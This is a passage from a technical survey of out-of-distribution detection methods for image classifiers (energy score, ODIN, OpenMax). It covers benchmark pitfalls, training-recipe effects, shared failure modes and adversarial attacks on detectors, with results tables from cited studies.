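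The choice of test images matters more. Zhang and colleagues note that most OOD datasets in earlier papers would count as far-OOD in their benchmark. The few near-OOD tests in the ODIN paper showed little improvement.

The versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN that Liang and colleagues used also had obvious artefacts from resizing. A detector can reject such images because of the artefacts rather than what they show, so the benchmark leaves out both datasets.

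The artefacts can't explain all of ODIN's early success, though. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, ODIN wrongly accepted more of the resized pictures than of the cropped ones. The artefacts may have helped other kinds of detector more, such as the one based on Mahalanobis distances, which rejected most of the resized LSUN pictures in the energy paper.

ODIN also had an advantage in its own paper, where its settings were tuned separately for each OOD dataset. In the skin-disease test by Kim and colleagues, ODIN did not have that advantage, and its AUROC was almost the same as MSP's.

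### Learning to recognise a dataset

A detector tuned on images from one out-of-distribution dataset can still have an unfair advantage when tested on different images from the same dataset. It may have learned what distinguishes that dataset, which is little help in detecting out-of-distribution images from other sources. Lee and Kang measured this advantage on 11 public ImageNet networks and on six types of network they trained on CIFAR-100.

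Lee and Kang fitted each detector in two ways and tested both versions on the same images. They fitted the first version on ID images and half of one OOD dataset, then used the other half for the test. They fitted the second on ID images and all the other OOD datasets, so the test dataset had no part in fitting it. They call the difference in AUROC between the two versions the inflation.

The table gives average AUROC in percent. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own detector, combines the distance to the nearest class average with the variance of the distances to all class averages. It needs no tuning.

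| What the detector fits | ImageNet, familiar dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, familiar dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 weights on summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| One weight for each feature | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the detector with one weight per feature has an FPR95 of 5.0% when the dataset is familiar and 35.3% when it is new. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, and its AUROC on a new dataset is six points below that of VarRatio, which requires no fitting.

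Ordinary overfitting, where a model with too many parameters memorises its examples, doesn't explain this. A neural network with about 140,000 parameters that used only the 13 summary scores had an inflation of 3.5 points on ImageNet. The detector with one weight per feature had far fewer parameters but an inflation of 7.3 points.

The inflation depends more on whether the detector's inputs show which classes an image is close to. Suppose most of the outsiders in one dataset look like birds. A detector that receives a separate distance for each class can learn to reject anything close to the bird classes, which won't help with outsiders that look like vehicles. Lee and Kang tested this by giving a detector the same distances either in class order or sorted by size. Sorting hides which distance belongs to which class, and it reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from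 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

They also derive the size of the effect for detectors that compute a weighted sum. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of an OOD dataset and those of ID images, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average difference for the other OOD datasets. The loss in separation on a new dataset is then

(length of Δ) × (1 − cos θ)

where separation is the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, in standard deviations. If Δ has a length of 2 and θ is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 2 to 1. With bell-shaped scores, that lowers AUROC from 92% to 76%. If every OOD dataset differed from the training images in the same direction, θ would be zero and nothing would be lost.

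The formula assumes that in-distribution and out-of-distribution features have the same spread. Even so, its predictions ranked 274 combinations of network and input in nearly the same order as the measured inflation did, with a rank correlation of 0.973 (1 would mean identical order).

The energy score at T = 1 and MSP have nothing to fit, so they can't benefit from this effect. ODIN and OpenMax each have two main settings, but Lee and Kang tested neither method. They did measure the inflation from choosing a single constant. It was 0.02 points or less when they used the benchmark's designated tuning dataset, which is reassuring about the benchmark. When they used the test dataset, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN, it was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning a network on auxiliary outliers adjusts all its weights to them, so its results may be inflated much more than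 ODIN's.

### The effect of the training recipe

All the benchmark results above come from networks with fairly plain training. Training the same architecture differently can reverse the ranking of the scores.

Lee and Kang tested two torchvision versions of ResNet-50. The first uses the original training recipe, and the second adds newer techniques that improve accuracy, including label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. The table also includes several transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The values are AUROC percentages averaged over the five ImageNet test sets.

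| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 81.14 | 83.91 | 83.62 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 77.50 | 73.23 | 52.52 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 80.60 | 77.00 | 71.95 |
| ViT-B/16 SWAG (transformer) | 86.07 | 88.16 | 87.95 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 79.33 | 72.05 | 64.05 |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 87.47 | 88.23 | 87.11 |
| Average of all 11 networks | 82.01 | 80.83 | 75.81 |

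On the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, the energy score was little better than guessing. Averaged over all 11 networks, it was six points worse than MSP. On the six CIFAR-100 networks, which Lee and Kang trained without label smoothing or mixup, the energy score did better than MSP, with an average AUROC of 77.5% compared with 76.0%.

Krumpl and colleagues used their 56 ResNet-50 networks to study a wider range of training methods. These included image augmentation, adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to different views of the same picture. They tested 21 detectors, including MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and ODIN, but not OpenMax. They used the benchmark's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, as well as synthetic images and very simple images, such as digits and pictures of clothing.

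More accurate networks weren't reliably better at detection. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, so higher accuracy brought no improvement on average and perhaps a slight loss. MSP benefited strongly from higher accuracy below 76.2%.

Krumpl and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each part of the experiment. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21%, much more than the network or the detector alone. When they excluded the near-OOD images, which were hard for every detector, the combination's share rose to 33%. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on another, even one with the same architecture.

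One of the 21 detectors was an earlier design of their own, but their paper doesn't propose a new one.

Some changes to training improve the baseline, MSP. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training with AugMix raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.02% to 77.49%. None of the three methods improved on MSP in that test. AugMix also raised accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63%, but it requires retraining the network.

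### Why smaller logits harm the energy score

Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and the newer torchvision recipe narrow the range of maximum logits, so the values for ID and OOD images overlap more. The loss functions may explain the narrower range.

Ordinary labels give the correct class a target probability of 1. The loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead, so training never gives the network a reason to stop widening the gap. Label smoothing replaces the 1 with a slightly lower target. With 1,000 classes and a typical setting, the correct class gets a target of 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads the others by

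log(0.9001 / 0.0001) = 9.1

and any larger lead increases the loss. Familiar images that would have had very different logits all end up with leads close to 9.1 or below.

Mixup has a similar effect. It blends two training images and their labels, for example 70% dog and 30% cat. The training loss on that blend is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and blends their labels in the same way. Neither technique directly limits the logits on unblended images, but both discourage very large ones.

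Smaller logits harm the energy score in the same way as a high temperature. Dividing all of a network's logits by 10 and computing the energy score at T = 1 ranks images exactly as the original logits do at T = 10. The many small exponentials then make up more of the sum, and with 1,000 classes they can together exceed the largest one.

An invented example with 1,000 classes and a mean logit of zero shows the result. For the ID image, one logit is far higher than the other 999, which are nearly equal. For the OOD image, no single logit stands out, but the logits are spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5.

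| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 6.0 | about 4.9 |
| MSP | 0.29 | about 0.04 |
| −E at T = 1 | 7.24 | about 8.03 |

MSP and the maximum logit rank the two images correctly, but the energy score ranks the OOD image as more in-distribution than the ID image. The exponentials of the ID image's logits sum to about 1,396, with 403 from the largest logit and 993 from the other 999. The exponentials of the OOD image's more scattered logits sum to about 3,080. Label smoothing makes this error more likely because it trains the network to give all the wrong classes equal logits on ID images but doesn't constrain the logits on OOD images.

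If all the logits were three times as large, −E would be about 18 for the ID image and 15 for the OOD image, which would rank them correctly. Setting T to 1/3 has the same effect on the ranking, so a temperature below 1 might fix the energy score on such networks.

Lowering T would probably not fully repair the energy score. As T approaches 0, the score approaches the maximum logit, which reached only 73.2% on the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, compared with 77.5% for MSP. The recipe must therefore do more than shrink the logits.

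### Networks trained with other losses

Replacing cross-entropy altogether can change what a logit means. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks with four different losses and tested them on the benchmark's datasets:

- Cross-entropy raises the probability of the correct class.
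- Prototype loss gives each class a point in feature space and moves images towards the point for their class.
- Triplet loss moves images of the same class closer together than images of different classes.
- Average precision loss ranks the images of each class above all other images for that class's score.

They trained each network five times. The table shows accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

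| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95 / 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 / 80.94 / 80.46 | 86.66 / 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 95.06 / 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 / 79.95 / 79.85 | 86.07 / 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | 93.56 / 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 / 76.95 / 80.50 | 68.12 / 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Average precision | 94.93 / 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 / 79.32 / 77.68 | 86.71 / 82.47 / 90.54 |

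Cross-entropy loss gave the most consistent detection. Triplet loss and average precision loss did slightly better on CIFAR-10, but on the two larger datasets triplet loss had much lower accuracy and average precision loss had lower AUROC.

Genç and colleagues used a different detection score for some losses, so the table compares combinations of a loss and a score. They tested three scores: MSP, the distance to the nearest training image, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. They didn't test the energy score, ODIN or OpenMax.

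How well the energy score would work depends on the training loss. A network trained with triplet loss has no logits, so the score can't be computed. With prototype loss, each logit is the negative of a scaled squared distance to a prototype, so moving away from every prototype lowers all the logits and raises the energy. Morteza and Li showed that energy can match a density when the logits have this form, so the score might work well. The exact average precision loss depends only on how the images are ranked for each class. Doubling every logit doesn't change the ranking, so the loss doesn't fix the scale of the logits, and a temperature of 1 would have no special meaning.

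Genç and colleagues also scored their cross-entropy networks with entropy. On ImageNet-200, entropy reached 83.54% and 91.16%, compared with 82.50% and 90.86% for the energy score in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, entropy was ahead by 0.03 points on near-OOD images and 0.7 on far-OOD images. The comparison is rough because the networks came from separate training runs with slightly different settings. Still, a score that uses only the softmax probabilities seems able to match the energy score on ordinary networks.

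### Transformers and large pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that classify ImageNet more accurately than a ResNet-50 (81.1% and 81.6%, compared with 76.2%), but found no clear improvement in detecting out-of-distribution images. They suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit the older convolutional networks on which researchers designed them.

The results from Lee and Kang suggest that training matters at least as much as architecture. The energy score reached 72.0% on one ViT-B/16 and 88.0% on another, SWAG, which first learned to predict the hashtags of a huge collection of photographs. MSP was almost nine points better than the energy score on the first ViT-B/16 but two points worse on SWAG.

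Some of the strongest networks in that comparison may have SSB-hard results that are too optimistic. SwinV2-B, for example, was first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which SSB-hard takes its "unknown" classes, so it may already have learned to recognise them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two large pretrained models with the same transformer architecture. They used the image-text model CLIP without training it on ImageNet, and scored it with MSP and the maximum logit. CLIP detected far-OOD images substantially better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 learned its features from unlabelled images, and they trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier in every detection test and in accuracy. Both models learned from very large image collections, so the "unknown" classes may have been familiar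 to them too.

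## Errors that all three methods share

The energy score, ODIN and OpenMax all use features that a network learned in order to tell its known classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such features are a poor basis for deciding whether an image comes from outside those classes. Logit-based scores mostly measure how certain the network is about which known class to choose, and distance-based scores measure how unusual an image's features are. Both can miss an image from outside the known classes if the network classifies it confidently and its features are ordinary, and both can wrongly flag an image from a known class if the network is uncertain and the features are unusual.

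### Unknown objects with familiar features

A network that only has to separate cars from trucks doesn't need features for fur or legs. Li and colleagues trained a LeNet-5, a small early image classifier, on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It confidently labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidence covered the same range on dogs as on real trucks.

A ResNet-18 trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. Dogs share most of the features that separate cats from vehicles, so the network represented dogs and cats in nearly the same way. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7% on the dogs, barely better than guessing.

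The energy score and OpenMax can't distinguish an out-of-distribution image from an in-distribution one with identical features. Both images have the same logits, so they get the same score under any formula based on the logits. ODIN is a partial exception because it changes each image using the pixel gradient, which also depends on the network's earlier layers. It could therefore give the two images different scores, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that the out-of-distribution image would get the lower one.

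Networks with 1,000 classes need many more features than these small ones, yet they make the same kind of error. On the "striped" pictures in the Textures dataset, logit-based scores from ImageNet networks did about as well as guessing. Stripes probably help these networks recognise zebras and tigers. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability (MSP) and over 60% for the maximum logit and the energy score.

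*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident mistakes on new classes that closely resemble known ones.

### Missing features and new features

Logit-based scores may work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes this explanation for the success of the maximum logit. An unknown object usually activates fewer of the features that count towards a known class, so its largest logit is lower. In one test, a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes had about ten features with activations above 1 on known images, but only six on images of the other four classes.

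To find out which features matter, researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and boats, and tested it on seven others. They blurred the object in each known image and left the background sharp. A feature whose activation fell must have been responding to the object. Each feature's contribution to a logit is its activation times its weight, so they could work out which features lowered the logit of an unknown object.

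For the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, the features' contributions to that logit totaled 7.5 less than for typical images of the predicted class. Of this difference, 6.2 came from weak activation of features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. If the image had scored low because it showed something new, features that lower the class's logit should have been more active than usual, but those that respond to an object's presence accounted for only 0.13 of the difference.

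This analysis depends on the signs of the weights, which would mean little if training could shift a feature's weights for all classes by the same amount. Dietterich and Guyer found that each feature's weights averaged almost exactly zero across the classes, which they attribute to small initial weights and weight decay. This supports the earlier derivation that weight decay keeps the mean logit nearly constant.

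The hypothesis should also apply to the energy score, which is usually close to the maximum logit. Dietterich and Guyer apply it to ODIN as well, because ODIN still measures how well an image fits a known class after changing the image to raise its softmax score. In their own experiments, they did not see this change raise the scores of known images more than those of unknown images, contrary to the gradient measurements in the ODIN paper.

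A detector that flags images for lacking familiar features will miss a new object beside a familiar one. A dog next to an unknown machine can activate all the usual dog features, which gives the whole picture a high maximum logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

Some information about new objects may reach the features but not the logits. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training gives small weights to features that don't help separate the known classes, even if those features would help detect unknown ones. For example, an activation of 4 with a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.04 to a logit. OpenMax in its original form measures distances between logits, so that activation would barely affect them. Rabinowitz and colleagues combine the unweighted features with the weighted ones and report that both improve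 detection.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) also tries to detect new features directly, by measuring what the familiar features leave unexplained. It reports fewer missed anomalies but notes that a pretrained network may not represent truly new features well.

### Familiar images that are hard to classify

Many ImageNet images show several objects but have only one label. A network may divide its probability between a desk and the computer on it, although both are known classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and confirmed that networks were much less confident about them than about other ImageNet images. Logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating these images from those in ImageNet-OOD, whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's 1,000.

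MSP made the same error on the invented example of a dog that looks like a cat. The energy score partly compensates, because other logits close to the largest one also raise the score, but this doesn't help if the largest logit is low. OpenMax can fail too, as it did on the picture of an agama and a jeep.

Hiding the object can also make a familiar image hard to recognize. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, the maximum logit separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 67.1%. Blurring the object in only the known images reduced this to 54.0%. The blur removed most of the object's content, so a mild blur would probably reduce the AUROC less.

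### Distance from a class average

OpenMax treats distance from a class's average logits as evidence that an image is unknown. Bendale and Boult supported this idea partly with plots of activation vectors, in which the patterns for unknown images visibly differed from the class average. But an image can be far from the average in a direction unrelated to whether it is unknown.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for ID images and on 2 for OOD images, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups are equally common, an image with a value of −3 is about 3,000 times as likely to be ID as OOD, while an image with a value of 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely to be OOD as ID. A detector that measures distance from 0 nevertheless ranks the first image as more likely to be OOD, because −3 is farther from 0 than 1.5 is.

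In this example, ranking by distance gives an AUROC of 86%, while treating every higher value as more suspicious gives 92%. The second rule requires knowing which side the outsiders are on. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 8%, while the distance score would still reach 86%. Distance is therefore a reasonable choice when the designer knows nothing about the outsiders, even though it isn't the best score for any particular kind of outsider.

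Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and the directions that help detect OOD images vary between OOD datasets. Li and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet networks, using Mahalanobis distance rather than OpenMax. They used both ID and OOD images to select a few directions that separated the two groups well, then measured distance only along those. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. On one transformer, however, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A designer therefore can't choose the right directions without examples of the OOD images the network will face.

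A more accurate description of the known classes doesn't necessarily improve detection of out-of-distribution images. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured spread of ResNet-50 features with an equal spread in every direction, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The fit to ImageNet's features got worse, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. This is mildly encouraging for OpenMax, since Euclidean distance is one of the two distances it combines.

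Dietterich and Guyer also found that Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the maximum logit. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, its AUROC was 59.7%, compared with 88.3% for the maximum logit. They suggest that the maximum logit does better because it weights the features separately for each class. Other distance measures can work well. In near-OOD tests by Zhang and colleagues, the distance to nearby training images beat MSP and all three methods on CIFAR-10 but did worse than all of them on ImageNet-1K.

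### Larger models and training on outsiders

If missing features cause these errors, larger models trained on more varied images should help. Li and colleagues agree that such models help, but report that even the largest network they tested made many errors.

*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022) proposed oracle detectors as an upper limit on what better scoring could achieve. A later study estimated how much better a detector could do with a given network's features by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. This classifier is called an oracle because it learns from labelled OOD images, which a real detector wouldn't have.

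The test covered twelve networks, the largest of which was a version of DINOv2. Even with that network's features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below 100%. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images. On every network, the oracle did better than all six ordinary detectors, which included MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score.

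The gap between the detectors and the oracle also weakens part of the argument about missing features. A large network's features evidently contain most of the information needed to recognise these out-of-distribution images, but a post-hoc detector has no way to find that information without first being given examples of them.

Training on auxiliary outliers gives a network examples of only some kinds of out-of-distribution images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unknown" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

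On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure improved detection for most OOD datasets but not for MNIST's handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes that came from other collections or had noise, blur or other damage. Teaching a network to be uncertain about many unfamiliar images seems to make it less reliable on familiar objects that look different from those in its training images.

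Energy fine-tuning might do less damage because it changes the size of the logits without pushing outliers' class probabilities to be equal, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

### Whether better classifiers make better detectors

All three methods can fail, but they are still useful. None of them measures novelty directly, but their scores respond to missing features, so they work whenever unknown objects lack the features of known ones. On ImageNet, all three rank far-OOD images correctly almost 90% of the time.

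Some evidence also suggests that detection improves as classifiers become more accurate. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on some of the classes in standard datasets and used other classes as unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones. However, the correlation was calculated across datasets ranging from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, and much of it could be due to easier datasets raising both accuracy and AUROC.

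Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because every network had the same known classes. The correlation was 0.88 with 1,000 unknown classes that resembled the known ones, and 0.63 with 1,000 less similar classes. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both tests. One vision transformer did better than expected from its accuracy, but its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" classes.

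Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. They expect a network with lower test error to have confidence that matches its accuracy more closely, which should make low confidence a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration concerns only images from the known classes, so the network that labelled dogs as trucks could still be perfectly calibrated on cars and trucks.

Better features are a simpler explanation, and an experiment by Dietterich and Guyer supports this. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unknown, then trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the logits of the ten known classes. Training on the additional classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The second network had to learn more specialised features, so an unknown object was less likely to activate the features of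 a known class.

Unlike Outlier Exposure, this method needs labels for the extra images, and it teaches the network to tell their classes apart instead of treating them all as unknown. It still requires training a new network.

Later tests suggest that higher accuracy helps only up to a point. Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of MSP against ImageNet accuracy for 54 networks. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy among the weaker networks, but above about 75% accuracy it varied much more and depended on what other images the network had been trained on. The strongest networks had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD, so their high scores may not carry over to classes absent from their training data.

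Krumpl and colleagues' results showed a similar limit. Their networks all had the same architecture and training images, so differences in outside data can't explain it. Improving a weak classifier will probably improve detection too, but improving one that is already as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 may not.

### Known classes in a new style

A drawing of a dog, or a photograph of a dog in fog, may lack many of the features that dogs have in the training images, so a detector can easily mistake it for an OOD image. Zhang and colleagues measure this error with full-spectrum evaluation, which adds such images to the ID test set and leaves the OOD images unchanged.

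For ImageNet, the added images come from three collections. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. The benchmark uses 10,000 of them. ImageNet-R shows known classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs newly collected to resemble the original test set.

Most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum evaluation. The paper's tables give full-spectrum results for MSP and two newer detectors, GradNorm and SHE, but not for the energy score, ODIN or OpenMax. GradNorm scores an image by the size of a gradient in the last layer, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored pattern for each class. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50, first in the standard evaluation and then in the full-spectrum one.

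| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 / 60.79 | 85.23 / 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 / 62.70 | 90.25 / 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 / 61.21 | 90.92 / 83.04 |

The three methods probably have similar losses. The blurring experiment showed that hiding familiar features harms the maximum logit. The energy score follows the maximum logit closely, and ODIN's high-temperature softmax approximates it. OpenMax, like SHE, compares each image with a stored pattern, and a change of style can move the image away from it.

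MOS, which trains a network to sort images into broad groups before naming a class, had the smallest drop in near-OOD AUROC, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Training with AugMix also helped, raising SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, but MSP's only to 63.14%.

### When rejecting a changed image is an error

Zhang and colleagues consider it a mistake to reject a known object because it looks different. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown. Rejection also wastes the classifier's ability to handle such images, since systems usually withhold predictions for rejected inputs.

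However, the classifier often gets these images wrong. The same ResNet-50 labelled 76.18% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 54.35% of the combined full-spectrum set, so its accuracy on the changed images alone must have been even lower. If it labelled 600 of 1,000 foggy photographs correctly, a detector that rejected exactly the other 400 would prevent every wrong label. Full-spectrum evaluation would still count all 400 rejections as errors.

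The PyTorch-OOD library uses the opposite convention and scores detectors higher for rejecting images from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The same decisions could therefore make a detector look better in one benchmark and worse in the other.

The right convention depends on what happens after a rejection. A wildlife camera that discards rejected pictures should accept a deer in fog, at least if the classifier can still recognise it. A hospital might prefer to send scans from an unfamiliar machine to a doctor, even when the classifier would have diagnosed them correctly, because a wrong diagnosis is worse than an unnecessary review.

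Li and colleagues point out that a classifier's outputs are a poor signal for users who do want to detect a new style or machine. Designers build and train classifiers to give the same answer when an object moves or the picture changes slightly. The better this works, the less the logits reflect such changes.

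## Images altered to deceive the detector

An attacker can change an image's pixels, usually by amounts too small to see, so that the classifier or the detector makes a mistake. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel value, often at 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

### Three errors that an attack can cause

Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, separate attacks on the detector from attacks on the classifier. An attack can cause one of three errors:

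- False familiarity: the detector accepts an altered OOD image.
- False novelty: the detector rejects an altered ID image.
- Unflagged misclassification: the classifier gives an altered ID image the wrong label, and the detector accepts it.

The names for the first two come from *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

False familiarity matters most when the detector is meant to block unfamiliar inputs, such as new kinds of malware. False novelty matters when rejections are disruptive, as when an attacker could make a self-driving car repeatedly hand control back to its driver. Unflagged misclassification is the main danger when people or machines act on the label, as when a car classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

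Karunanayake and colleagues call a detector robust at an image x if its decision is correct for x + δ, for every change δ no larger than ε. An altered image of a dog still shows a dog, so a robust detector must accept it even if the classifier labels it a truck. However, studies of misclassified images that the detector fails to flag often count rejecting that image as a success.

### Why each score is exposed

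The energy score is a differentiable function of the pixels, so an attacker who has the network can calculate which small changes raise or lower it. The tiny effects of changing each pixel add up, as they do when ODIN changes an image. In the earlier ODIN example, image B's largest logit rose by about 500 times the change made to each pixel value. At that rate, changing each value by about two brightness levels would raise image B's −E from 5.00 to the real dog's 9.05.

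Lowering a score can be harder than raising it. If an attack pushes image A's dog logit below 6, the cat logit still keeps −E at 6 or above until the attack lowers the cat logit too. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* examines a similar prediction, that amplifying some familiar features should be easier than hiding all of them.

ODIN's high-temperature softmax is also differentiable. The change ODIN makes to each image to aid detection offers little protection, because it is much smaller than the change in a typical attack and also raises the scores of altered out-of-distribution images.

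Raising one logit is often not enough to fool OpenMax, as the fooling images showed, because the activation vector can still be far from the class average. Raising only image B's dog logit from 5 to 10, the average for dogs, still leaves an outlier probability of 0.53, and the unknown class has a slightly higher probability than any other class. Raising the logit to 30 moves the vector farther from the average and makes rejection more certain. But the distance is also differentiable, so an attacker can reduce it by changing all the logits together.

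### Softmax against OpenMax

In 2017, Rozsa and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with either a softmax or an OpenMax output. Boult, one of OpenMax's inventors, was a co-author.

The researchers used 12 images: eight photographs that both versions classified correctly, two fooling images and two images of random noise. OpenMax initially rejected the fooling and noise images as unknown. The researchers tried to alter each image so that it would be classified as each of the other known classes. One type of attack aimed for a very high logit for the chosen class and very low logits for all others, while the other aimed for the chosen class's average activation vector. An attack succeeded if the chosen class ranked first within 500 steps.

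The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the 12 images.

| Target of the attack | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| One very high logit | 99.8 | 79.9 |
| The class average | 98.3 | 98.3 |

OpenMax stopped about a fifth of the attacks designed to produce one high logit, but it had no advantage against attacks designed to match the class average. Both kinds of attack made nearly invisible changes to the photographs. Bendale and Boult had reported that OpenMax could reject many adversarial images, but those images had been made to fool softmax.

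The test had no cut-off on the winning probability, although the original OpenMax method includes one. This may have made OpenMax look weaker than it is. For example, a picture of a stingray was classified as a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9%, which a cut-off might have rejected. However, each attack stopped as soon as the chosen class was ahead, so some could likely have reached a higher probability by continuing.

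### Attacks aimed at the classifier

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors, including the energy score and ODIN but not OpenMax. The researchers altered in-distribution images to change the classifier's label, without trying to fool the detector, and counted a detector as successful if it rejected the altered image. The classifiers were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class ImageNet subset, plus a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T transformer trained on the full ImageNet.

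The altered images come from four attacks. FGSM changes the image in one step, and PGD takes many smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Masked PGD can change one patch of the image by any amount, so the change is visible. The table gives AUROC in percent for telling altered images from ordinary ones, and its last column shows the results for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance.

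| Network and attack | MSP | Energy score | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, FGSM | 81.14 | 81.04 | 83.16 | 79.22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 43.62 | 39.61 | 33.25 | 84.48 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 86.85 | 84.71 | 83.99 | 79.60 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, masked PGD | 74.68 | 73.80 | 74.11 | 69.86 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, FGSM | 70.45 | 74.42 | 72.56 | 52.93 |
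| ResNet-50, ImageNet, PGD | 4.08 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 99.95 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, DeepFool | 60.76 | 63.79 | 65.46 | 49.18 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, masked PGD | 22.21 | 10.64 | 15.89 | 89.98 |

At the cut-off that accepts 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the energy score rejected about 49% of the DeepFool images, 24% of the FGSM images and less than 1% of the PGD images. (The published results for the 200-class subset and Swin-T are identical, probably through a copying error, so they are left out here.)

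An AUROC of 0.12% means that the detector scored nearly every image altered by PGD as more in-distribution than nearly every ordinary image. PGD probably keeps raising the wrong class's logit after the label has changed, which also raises −E. A detector that also rejected unusually high scores would catch these images, but an attacker could evade it by stopping PGD earlier.

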